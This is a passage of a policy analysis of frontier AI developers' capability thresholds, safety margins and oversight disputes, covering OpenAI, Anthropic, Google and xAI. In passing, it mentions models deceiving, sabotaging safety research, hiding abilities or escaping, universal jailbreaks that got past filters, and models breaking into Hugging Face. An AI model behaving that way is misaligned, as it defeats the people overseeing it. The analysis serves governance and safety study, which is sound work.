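In February 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this coding model had passed the warning levels on all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability, so it concluded only that it could not rule High out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High, as quoted in Fortune (2026), which sounds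 like a finding that the company had not made.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it suspected Astra had met the Critical threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, using results only a few days old. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold.

| Date | Model | The developer's wording | What changed |
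|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "Not yet determined" whether it needed ASL-3 | Filters that block weapons-related answers, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems holding the model's weights |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No "definitive evidence" of High capability in biology | Refusals and expert review of flagged requests |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | "Cannot rule out" High in cybersecurity | Automatic monitoring, action against suspicious accounts, and identity checks for people who often use the riskiest functions |
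| August 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Cannot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity | A pause in some internal work |
| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Now believe" it meets Critical | Stronger safeguards, including for release |

In biology, neither company had confirmed its suspicion by February 2026, when OpenAI was still "treating" new models as High. Cyber capability is easier to confirm because other people can check what a model finds. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers and rated it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity.

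### Did OpenAI apply all the safeguards?

When a developer applies a threshold's safeguards as a precaution, people can still dispute whether it has applied all of them. Nolan (2026) describes one such dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop a model with High cyber capability from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, the company may have broken California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

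OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex needed these safeguards only if it had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but was confident that it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's system card supports part of the allegation. The company admits there that the framework could give the impression that any internal use of a High cyber model requires the safeguards, however autonomous the model is. It also says that it did not monitor internal use in real time, and that its monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against these risks. OpenAI and Midas therefore disagree less about what OpenAI did than about whether the framework required more.

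OpenAI also used a different burden of proof for each ability. It applied safeguards for hacking because it could not rule the capability out, but decided that safeguards for autonomy were unnecessary because the model had not demonstrated the capability. Yet it had no robust test of autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. In the same card, OpenAI says that the model's performance on simulated networks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy". If OpenAI had judged autonomy as cautiously as hacking, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

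OpenAI's condition has a sensible rationale, since a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to succeed at escaping or sabotaging research. But OpenAI explained the condition only when it released the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Midas Project's case and reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin.

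California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented these safeguards.

### Why Anthropic's thresholds did not create agreement

Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help people agree about risk. When a model reached one, Anthropic was to add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. In February 2026, when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said this had largely failed. It had found fixed capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and because it was uncertain itself, it had only "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

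Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" lies between two standards of proof. Suppose the developer of Larch, the hypothetical model, will call it safe only if the chance that it has a dangerous capability is below 5%, and governments will regulate the whole industry only if that chance is above 80%. At 30%, the developer has to pay for safeguards but can't persuade anyone else to do the same. Several more generations of models may pass before the evidence puts the chance above 80%.

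Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to convince others to act. Nine months after applying ASL-3 to Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic could tolerate this ambiguity at ASL-3, which it says it introduced at reasonable cost, but the next levels would have cost much more. Karnofsky says people generally understood the old policy to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or accepting similarly severe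 restrictions. The research organization RAND had described its highest security level as "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine the levels' purpose. Instead, it dropped the implied promise to pause. It kept its ASL-3 protections and added a roadmap of public but nonbinding safety goals, along with a Risk Report every three to six months. Williams and Freund note that the earlier promise had always been conditional, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

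### The pressure to declare a capability absent

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's assessment of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its rules would require it to slow down or pause on its own. He thought that could be "extremely damaging" to Anthropic and would do little good while its competitors continued. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities, or that the company's safeguards would be strong enough, but he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

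Karnofsky worked closely on the policy, and companies rarely benefit from admissions like this, so his account of the pressure is credible. But he had spent a year arguing for the change, which gave him a reason to emphasize the old policy's faults. His assurance about the judgments is weaker evidence, because people under pressure may not notice how it affects them.

Pressure can also bias a series of decisions without making any one of them unreasonable. Suppose five cases are so close that an impartial judge would be equally likely to decide each one either way. If the cases are independent, the chance that the judge would decide all five in the company's favor is about 3%. But a company that decided all five in its own favor could defend each decision separately.

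Anthropic's decisions are consistent with this pressure but don't prove that it affected them. When the company couldn't rule out the capability in Opus 4, it applied the ASL-3 protections, which were manageable. Transformer reports that with Opus 4.6, Anthropic found the case for ruling out the next weapons threshold "less clear" than it would have liked. The company was also uncertain about the threshold for automated AI research, but it declared neither threshold reached. The evidence of danger may have been weaker at these higher thresholds, but declaring them reached would also have placed a heavier burden on Anthropic.

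Companies don't always give in to this pressure. With Astra, OpenAI paused some internal work because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. Both decisions came after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company was under unusual scrutiny.

Critics objected that Anthropic had changed a policy others relied on. In a reply to Karnofsky, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". He called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise", although he had always thought the promised security was unachievable. Evan Hubinger, one of those employees, answered that the policy had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that he had never claimed the conditions wouldn't change.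 Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

Gallagher accepts that the pressure was real but thinks the requirements failed because they applied to Anthropic alone. She cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they prefer it to keeping a promise they had doubted Anthropic would honor.

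Karnofsky and Gallagher agree that a company has trouble judging a question fairly when one answer would badly damage it. Karnofsky wants to reduce the damage so the company can answer honestly, while Gallagher wants independent checks and standards that companies don't write themselves. Under Karnofsky's approach, a company with less to lose from admitting danger may also work less hard on safeguards. He expects public goals, and embarrassment at missing them, to provide enough pressure, but concedes he can't be confident of this.

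### When the wording leaves the verdict to the company

One way to test a threshold is to imagine someone who distrusts the company applying it. If that person and the company can both read the rule correctly, look at the same evidence, and still reach opposite verdicts, then the rule doesn't settle the question, and whoever has the authority to declare a verdict decides it.

Google's rule about when to repeat its safety evaluations is open to interpretation. The company promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that it had carried out additional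 ones. A critic could call the higher score a material increase, and Google could answer that one benchmark doesn't measure overall performance.

A numerical limit still leaves the decision to the company if the company also decides when the limit applies. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

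Developers also decide whether their safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, criticizes the framework for generally not specifying how much assurance safeguards must provide. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its testers found six universal jailbreaks, prompts that consistently got past one of the main filters. AISI developed another in about ten hours, which worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 attempts. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because it could detect misuse in other ways and fix weaknesses as they appeared. That may be a reasonable judgment, but someone else could have used the word "sufficiently" to justify delaying the release.

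A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to keep the wording vague, because a vague rule is hard to break. Gallagher says Anthropic responded to Senate Bill 53 with a separate, thinner document that doesn't tie its risk levels to binding safeguards. OpenAI also published a document about its legal duties in May 2026, but it says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

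OpenAI promised in February to make that framework's condition about long-range autonomy more explicit. The rewrite, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported on, should do this. That would prevent another argument about what the text means, but only by adopting OpenAI's own interpretation. In November, OpenAI was still using "Critical" as a rating for new models.

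### What outsiders can see and whether they can say no

The table compares several groups that can check a developer's decision. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a government body that tests models.

| Who checks | What they may see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Internal test results and safeguards reports | Make a recommendation to management |
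| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports | Refuse to approve a report when the decision to proceed relies partly on how much risk Anthropic adds |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Risk Reports with few or no redactions | Publish a review |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, from inside the company | Assess them and publish under agreed rules |
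| AISI and CAISI | Models before release, if the developer grants access | Test them and report the results |

Anthropic's board and trust have a clear power to refuse approval, but only in some cases, and both are part of the company's own governance. At OpenAI, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's determinations. OpenAI says these determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, but does not promise that they will be.

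Anthropic's outside reviewers must be free of major conflicts of interest, but Anthropic appoints them. Their reviews are not required until a model reaches a very high threshold, and Karnofsky gives two reasons for this. First, reviewers would comment with authority on confidential matters, so the company would struggle to answer unfair criticism in public. Second, suitable reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the nonprofits that could do the work, and these employees might donate to them. He concedes that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower and says that Anthropic is trying to begin regular reviews before they are required.

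OpenAI has started to bring in outside organizations to assess its work from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Assessors who work on site may notice problems that they would miss if they only tested a finished model for a week or two. But OpenAI says the assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it may not ask the assessors whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

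OpenAI's plan includes rules for resolving disputes and publishing results. These rules are especially important for assessors who can't stop a release, because publicity may be their only way to influence the company. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that requiring the developer's approval before evaluators publish can weaken this influence, even if the developer changes nothing.

Governments could give outsiders more power by requiring independent audits. Gallagher supports auditing but warns that an auditor who checks a company against its own weak rules will probably find that it has complied. She prefers the system used in American accounting, where a federal regulator oversees an independent nonprofit that writes the standards. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the goals and license private organizations to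 develop ways of meeting them. The writer Dean Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

For now, the law acts mainly after the fact. Senate Bill 53 carries a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much in less than half an hour when its annual sales were approaching $20 billion. In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification.

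An independent body with the power to decide could settle some of these disputes much more easily than others. It could have ruled on the wording of OpenAI's framework before GPT-5.3-Codex was released, since that required no new experiments. But the evidence didn't exist to show whether Anthropic's Opus 4 would help a novice build a weapon, so the body could only have decided how much doubt to accept. It would also have its own bias, toward caution, since people are more likely to blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed than for a useful product it delayed.

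## How wide would a safety margin have to be?

Since tests can miss abilities and go out of date, a developer may decide to act before a test shows that its model is dangerous. A safety margin is the gap between the test result that triggers action and the level of capability the developer considers dangerous. With a wide enough margin, the developer doesn't need to know exactly what its model can do, only that the model is well short of that level.

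### What the margin has to cover

A model can reach a dangerous capability before its developer is ready. Testers may have underestimated what the model can do, and the developer's models will keep improving before the next test. Even after a test result triggers a warning, the developer needs time to build safeguards, check that they work and turn them on.

The margin has to cover the progress made between a model narrowly missing the alarm threshold and safeguards being ready. Suppose a developer tests its best model every three months and needs another three months to put safeguards in place. If the model scores just below the threshold in January, the developer won't discover the problem until April, and the safeguards won't be ready until July. The threshold therefore has to allow for six months of progress.

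If capability grows by doubling at regular intervals, the highest safe level for the alarm is

*A* = *D* / (*m* × 2^((*i* + *s*) / *d*))

Here *D* is the danger line, *m* is the factor by which the test understates the model's ability, *i* is the time between tests, *s* is the time needed for safeguards, and *d* is the doubling time. The errors multiply, so a few moderate errors can require a very wide margin.

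Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its 80% time horizon on cyber tasks reaches 40 hours, or one working week. (This danger line is invented.) AISI's leading models had time horizons of about 2 hours when tested with a small token budget and 14 hours with a large one, so a developer using the small budget would understate the time horizon about sevenfold. If time horizons double every four months, six months of progress adds a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The alarm must therefore be at

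40 / (7 × 2.8) ≈ 2 hours

If Larch, the hypothetical model, falls just short of triggering this alarm, its measured time horizon is 2 hours but its real one is 14. Six months later, when the safeguards become ready, the developer's best model will have a time horizon of about 40 hours.

### What if progress is faster?

The necessary margin depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI had estimated 4.7 months for its cyber tasks, which is a little longer than in the example and would put the alarm at about 2 hours and 20 minutes. But that estimate used the small budget, and the danger line concerns what models can do with a large one. With the large budget, the recent trend was about 60% steeper, and The Decoder reported a doubling time of 40 to 50 days. If the time horizon doubles every 45 days, it grows about 17-fold in six months, and the alarm would have to be set at about 21 minutes.

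The 45-day figure comes from one year of models and one kind of task, and progress that fast may not last. If a developer assumes 45 days when the truth is four months, it will raise the alarm too early. But if it assumes four months when the truth is 45 days, and sets its alarm at 2 hours, its model could pass the danger line in a little over two months, before the developer has run its next test.

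The factor of seven may also grow, since McFadyen and colleagues found that fixed budgets can increasingly understate what newer models can do. If the large-budget trend stays 60% steeper, the large-budget time horizon will triple each time the small-budget one doubles, and the first doubling will raise the factor from 7 to between 10 and 11. But it may not rise that quickly, since for another recent model AISI measured about 40 minutes with the small budget and 4 hours with the large one, a factor of six.

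A factor of seven is also too low to cover everything the testers missed. The latest models AISI tested scored even higher with budgets of more than 100 million tokens, twice the large budget in the example. The factor also leaves out any gains an attacker could get from a better scaffold or further training. If those doubled the time horizon again, the alarm would have to move from 2 hours to 1 hour.

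### Margins in actual policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, aimed for a sixfold "safety buffer" in effective compute between the warning threshold and the dangerous level. Effective compute is roughly the computing needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of training. A model just below the warning threshold at one test could therefore have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, which would still leave it a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. That remaining factor had to cover any abilities the testers missed and any training that continued during testing.

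Anthropic also planned to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Its threshold allowed for some missed capability by counting a model as dangerous if further training costing less than 1% of the original would make it so. If a test result suggested that a model was dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could write new tests if the old ones had been too cautious. Otherwise, it would resume training only after the safeguards for protecting the model were in place.

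Anthropic has since replaced this policy, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. The original buffer was more precise than most, but Anthropic could verify only that it had tested on schedule. Nobody knew how much computing it would take to produce a model that could help someone build a weapon, so Anthropic could not check that the alarm was set at one-sixth of that amount.

Google sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that none of its models will reach the critical level before the next regular round of tests. That assumption depends on fairly steady progress, so Google also tests after exceptional jumps in capability. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) described the alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels. In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google describes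 them as "marginally earlier". Neither document gives the distance, so outsiders can't tell whether Google narrowed the margin or only changed the wording.

Google may lower an alert threshold or test more often if faster progress makes the margin inadequate. It may also raise the threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risks are acceptable. This makes sense if the threshold was set too low, but it also lets the company dismiss an alert that it would otherwise have to act on.

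In 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark the ability to contribute to significant but not severe harm. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes them as an earlier layer of risk management. Google must assess and reduce risk at these lower levels too, so it may already have some safeguards in place when a model approaches a critical level.

The European Union requires a margin from developers that sign its code. Under the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories must decide whether each risk is acceptable by "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

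- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or the inaccuracy of similar assessments in the past
- the chance that safeguards will fail, for example because someone gets around them or turns them off.

The formula above doesn't account for safeguards failing. If they are likely to fail, the developer needs better safeguards as well as an earlier alarm. Elsewhere, the Code deals with the time needed to build safeguards. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and must act before proceeding if a risk is likely to become unacceptable soon.

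The Code doesn't specify a number, so one signatory could use a margin of 1.5 and another 20, and both could call them appropriate. Signatories must justify their criteria to the EU's AI Office in an unredacted framework, so someone outside the company can at least question the choice. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends "adequate margins of safety" without giving a size. It argues that governments, academics and civil society should help set the thresholds because companies shouldn't decide alone what is safe enough.

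METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leading ones, suggests a way for a developer to make its margin visible, which is to publish two scores for each test. One is an early warning threshold, below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The other is the score it would expect from a model that has the ability. Larch's developer treated any score over 70% on its biology questions as a warning, and Larch scored 78%. If the developer would expect a dangerous model to score 80%, Larch is almost at that level. If it would expect 98%, Larch may still be some way below it. Publishing both scores would let outsiders dispute either one specifically.

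### What happened when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics said this broke the company's public commitments, according to Fortune (2025). Google published a model card on April 16 and promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon. The May 9 version of the card contained the results.

In Google's tests of autonomous attacks, the March version of the model solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium tasks and 1 of 13 hard ones. It had reached the alert threshold for a level called Cyber Uplift 1, which Newman and colleagues describe as the ability to help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their cost, or the resources they require, by a factor of ten or more. Google concluded that the model had not reached the level itself, but that its models might in the foreseeable future.

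Google responded by planning to test more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. It repeated some of the cyber tests on the version labelled May 6 and found that this version hadn't reached the critical level either. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, then in force, the response could have affected the model's release if the available safeguards were not enough. Google didn't report any effect on the release.

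The margin did much of what Google intended. The alarm came before Google thought the model was dangerous, so the company had time to prepare. But the public learned of the alarm only after the launch and had to rely on Google's judgment that the critical level was still some way off. The tests also didn't show how far off it was, because Google didn't say how many hard tasks a model at the critical level would solve.

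A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. The original margin may have been generous, since a newer model was still within it. But once successive models have all reached the threshold, it does little to distinguish them, and Google needs other evidence to judge how much of the margin is left.

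### When a wider margin doesn't help

The margin in the example is so wide that current models have already reached the alarm threshold. With a four-month doubling time, the threshold is 2 hours on the small-budget test, which is about the level of AISI's leading models. With a 45-day doubling time, it is 21 minutes, and even the recent model that AISI measured at 40 minutes is past it. A developer that adopted this margin would have to apply the safeguards to all its best models immediately. That may be the right decision, but it would amount to a permanent rule that applied whatever the next model's test results were.

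A test that every model passes can't support a safety margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, so a much more capable model could have solved only one more, and the two scores wouldn't show which model was closer to a dangerous capability. The hard tasks left plenty of room for improvement, but there were only 13 of them. One success in 13 is compatible with a true success rate from less than 1% to about 36%, so chance alone could use up much of a margin based on those tasks.

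However, a wide margin can make testing easier at first. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it can't reliably show whether a model has reached a 40-hour danger line. It would be better at showing whether a model has reached a 2-hour alarm, because it has many tasks near that length. This advantage disappears once models pass the alarm and the developer wants to know how much further they can safely go.

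If a threshold describes a quality rather than a quantity, there may be no scale for measuring how close a model is to it. Google decided that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because the model did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottlenecks. That may be correct, but it doesn't show whether the next model will enable that progress. Because "consistently" has no numerical value, a developer can't set an alarm at a fixed fraction of it, such as one seventh. The developer can only choose a measurable substitute and estimate how a dangerous model would score on it, and both the choice and the estimate are open to dispute.

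The danger line itself may also be in the wrong place. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its estimates of harm from these weapons "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are so scarce. If experts thought the cyber danger line could be anywhere from 20 to 80 hours, a cautious developer would have to start from 20, which would halve every alarm level in the example.

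A margin for missed capability also can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. A biology test might measure what a model knows when the real obstacle is a novice's lack of laboratory skill. Lowering the alarm threshold from 70% to 40% would then flag more models, but it wouldn't show which of them help novices in the lab. A low score could still be evidence that a model lacks the necessary knowledge, but once every model knows enough to pass, the developer needs a different test.

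The same problem can arise in a test of the right skill if the model has too few tokens. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. With 2.5 million, a weak model and a model that could take over the whole network given more tokens would both score zero on completed attacks, and multiplying their scores by seven would leave both at zero. Counting completed steps would give some warning, but the developer would have to guess how many steps in a short attempt correspond to a complete attack in a longer one.

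The formula also assumes steady progress. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. To allow for a leap of that size on top of six months of normal progress, the developer in the example would need a margin of 13 months, which would lower the alarm from 2 hours to about 36 minutes. That margin would still be too small if the next leap were larger.

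### How to manage with a narrower margin

A developer can reduce the margin it needs by removing the errors that the margin has to cover. The table shows how far the alarm in the example could rise if the developer made three cumulative changes.

| What the developer does | Alarm with a four-month doubling time | Alarm with a 45-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the small budget, tests every three months, and needs three months for safeguards | 2 hours | 21 minutes |
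| Switches to the large budget | 14 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Prepares the safeguards in advance | 24 hours | 10 hours |
| Tests every month | 34 hours | 25 hours |

With all three changes, the developer could wait to raise the alarm until a model reached 25 hours, even if progress were very fast. These figures are optimistic because they assume that testing with the large budget reveals everything a model can do, and that the developer can run the tests and turn on the safeguards immediately. If testing with the large budget still missed half of the model's ability, every alarm level in the last three rows would have to be halved.

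The larger budget is the easiest improvement to make. AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt at one of its cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, so five attempts at all 71 tasks would cost about $3,500. Longer tasks cost more. AISI is trying to use cheaper runs to predict how a model would perform with a large budget, and to find the smallest budget beyond which extra tokens no longer help the model complete harder tasks. If this works, the developer could replace an assumed factor of seven with an estimate for each model.

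Once models have passed the old tests, harder ones would let developers measure again how far models are from a dangerous capability, but faster progress makes new tests obsolete sooner. Models will catch up with tasks ten times as long in about 13 months if the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, and in only about five months if it doubles every 45 days. Writing the tasks, checking them and paying people to attempt them may take almost five months, so developers have to start work on the next tests while the current ones are still difficult for models.

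The length of the tests also limits how often developers can run them. METR needs at least a week or two to measure a time horizon, and a laboratory trial with novices can take months. The Code of Practice allows signatories to run lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of time or training, and follow up with a full assessment if the results warrant one. Google uses general benchmarks after further training to help decide whether a new version needs its full tests. This saves time, but if the lighter test misses a new ability, the developer may not run the test that would have found it.

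Developers can prepare some safeguards long before they need them. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before its models reach critical levels, as part of normal development. Anthropic used its stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 partly for practice. A company can quickly turn on a filter it has already built and tested, so the margin doesn't have to include the months spent building it. If the company turns it on early, any false alarm will inconvenience users.

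Other safeguards take so long to build that no alarm could give enough warning. Suppose that protecting a model's weights from state-backed hackers takes two years. If the developer tests every three months and time horizons double every four months, it must allow for 27 months of progress, enough for time horizons to grow more than 100-fold. Even if the tests missed nothing, the alarm would have to be set at about 22 minutes, a level models passed long ago. The developer therefore has to use a forecast of future models to decide when to start work. METR's template includes a public timeline for reaching each level of security as capabilities grow, so outsiders could see whether the work was falling behind before any model reached the danger line.

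## Should a trigger that can be disputed be replaced by something else?

A capability trigger is meant to make a company do something burdensome that it would otherwise put off. Critics can argue that a disputable trigger will fail at this. When the evidence is ambiguous, a company can always find a defensible reason to say that its model hasn't reached the threshold, and it has the most reason to look for one when reaching the threshold would burden it most. The trigger then works only while the safeguards are easy to accept. Anthropic, for example, accepted the manageable ASL-3 protections but dropped its implied promise to pause, and it did so before any model had forced it to choose.

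A company can make its trigger harder to avoid by acting whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability. But as models improve, the company runs out of tests that could show a model lacks the capability, so every new model sets off the trigger. Testing then no longer helps anyone decide what to do, because the result is always the same.

Few people make this whole argument, but several make parts of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes Anthropic for abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Oliver Habryka argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research foresaw the other half of the problem when he predicted, in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, published by early 2025, that "inability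 arguments" would fail within a year. These arguments justify releasing a model on the grounds that it can't do anything dangerous.

### How sure does a developer have to be?

One reply is that an unclear threshold leaves only the models near it in dispute. A model that can't answer basic laboratory questions is clearly below the biology thresholds, and a model that finds dozens of serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox can clearly hack.

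For those, a developer doesn't need proof, just as a careful driver turns the headlights on at dusk. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, *C* the cost of acting needlessly, and *L* the loss from failing to act when the model does have it. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

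*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If the loss would be twenty times the cost, safeguards are justified when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The hypothetical model Larch still had a 15% chance of being dangerous after a negative test, so it should get the safeguards. With the better elicitation, the same negative result left only a 4% chance, which is just low enough to go without them. A test can therefore change the decision without settling what the model can do, but only if it rarely misses a capable model.

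A trigger that every model sets off may also have served its purpose, by making a safeguard a standing requirement. The developer can then concentrate its testing on the next threshold. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters for weapons-related content because it had to meet its ASL-3 standard, and it has kept those filters in place.

Giving up triggers is also risky. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, METR's Chris Painter worried that Anthropic's more flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the company accepts a little more risk each time and never reaches a point where it has to stop. With a threshold, even a disputed one, a company has to explain at some point why it is going ahead.

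### Who supplies the numbers?

A serious weakness of the rule is that people can also dispute *p*, *C* and *L*. The loss is especially hard to estimate because it depends on both the chance that an unprotected model would lead to a disaster and the damage the disaster would do. Suppose needless filters on Larch would cost $10 million, and an attack would do $200 billion of damage. An expert who thinks a capable, unprotected Larch would add one chance in 1,000 of such an attack puts *L* at $200 million and the bar at about 5%. Another, who thinks it would add one chance in 100,000, puts *L* at $2 million and the bar at 83%. There are no past attacks of this kind to show which expert is right.

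The answer also depends on whose losses count. Most victims of an attack would have no connection with the company, while the company pays much of the cost of a false alarm. If the company considers only the $20 million it might expect to lose through lawsuits and lost business, it will set the bar at 33% and release Larch without the filters.

But people who disagree about the numbers may still agree about what to do. At a probability of 15%, acting is the better choice as long as the loss is more than about six times the cost. Someone who thinks the loss is ten times the cost and someone who thinks it is a thousand times should therefore both want the safeguards. They would disagree only if the danger were less likely. At a probability of 1%, for example, the loss has to be more than 99 times the cost, so only the second person would want them.

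Under this rule, a developer also needs evidence precise enough to show which side of the bar a model is on. In Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, "unlikely" could mean any probability below 50%, so that answer couldn't show whether the probability was above or below a 5% bar.

The rule is less helpful about how strong the action should be, since it compares acting with doing nothing and a developer usually has several options. Suppose a capable, unprotected Larch would cause $200 million of harm on average, so that at a probability of 15% the expected harm is $30 million. Filters that cost $10 million and prevent 60% of the harm would bring the total expected cost down to $22 million. Restricting Larch to vetted customers might cost $18 million and prevent 90% of the harm, for a total of $21 million. Withholding Larch altogether would cost $100 million. Restricting access is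 therefore slightly better than filtering, but if the filters prevented 80% of the harm, their total would fall to $16 million and they would be the best choice. To choose well, the developer needs to know how effective its safeguards are, which tests of Larch's capability don't measure.

### What else could trigger action?

We have to ask the same questions about any replacement for capability triggers: what it measures, how people could dispute it and how early it would take effect.

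| Basis for action | What it measures | What people can dispute | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model does in tests | Elicitation, scoring and what the scores mean | Once there is a model to test |
| Training compute | Calculations used in training | Whether that much computing makes a model dangerous | Before training |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text | Whether the figure tracks danger, and whether companies' figures are comparable | During training |
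| Estimated risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Almost every number in the estimate | Before training, but only roughly |
| Incidents | Harm or misbehavior that has occurred | What caused it and what it implies | Afterwards |
| Safeguards | How well protections withstand attack | Whether the testers attacked hard enough | Before training, internal use or release |

### Limits on computing

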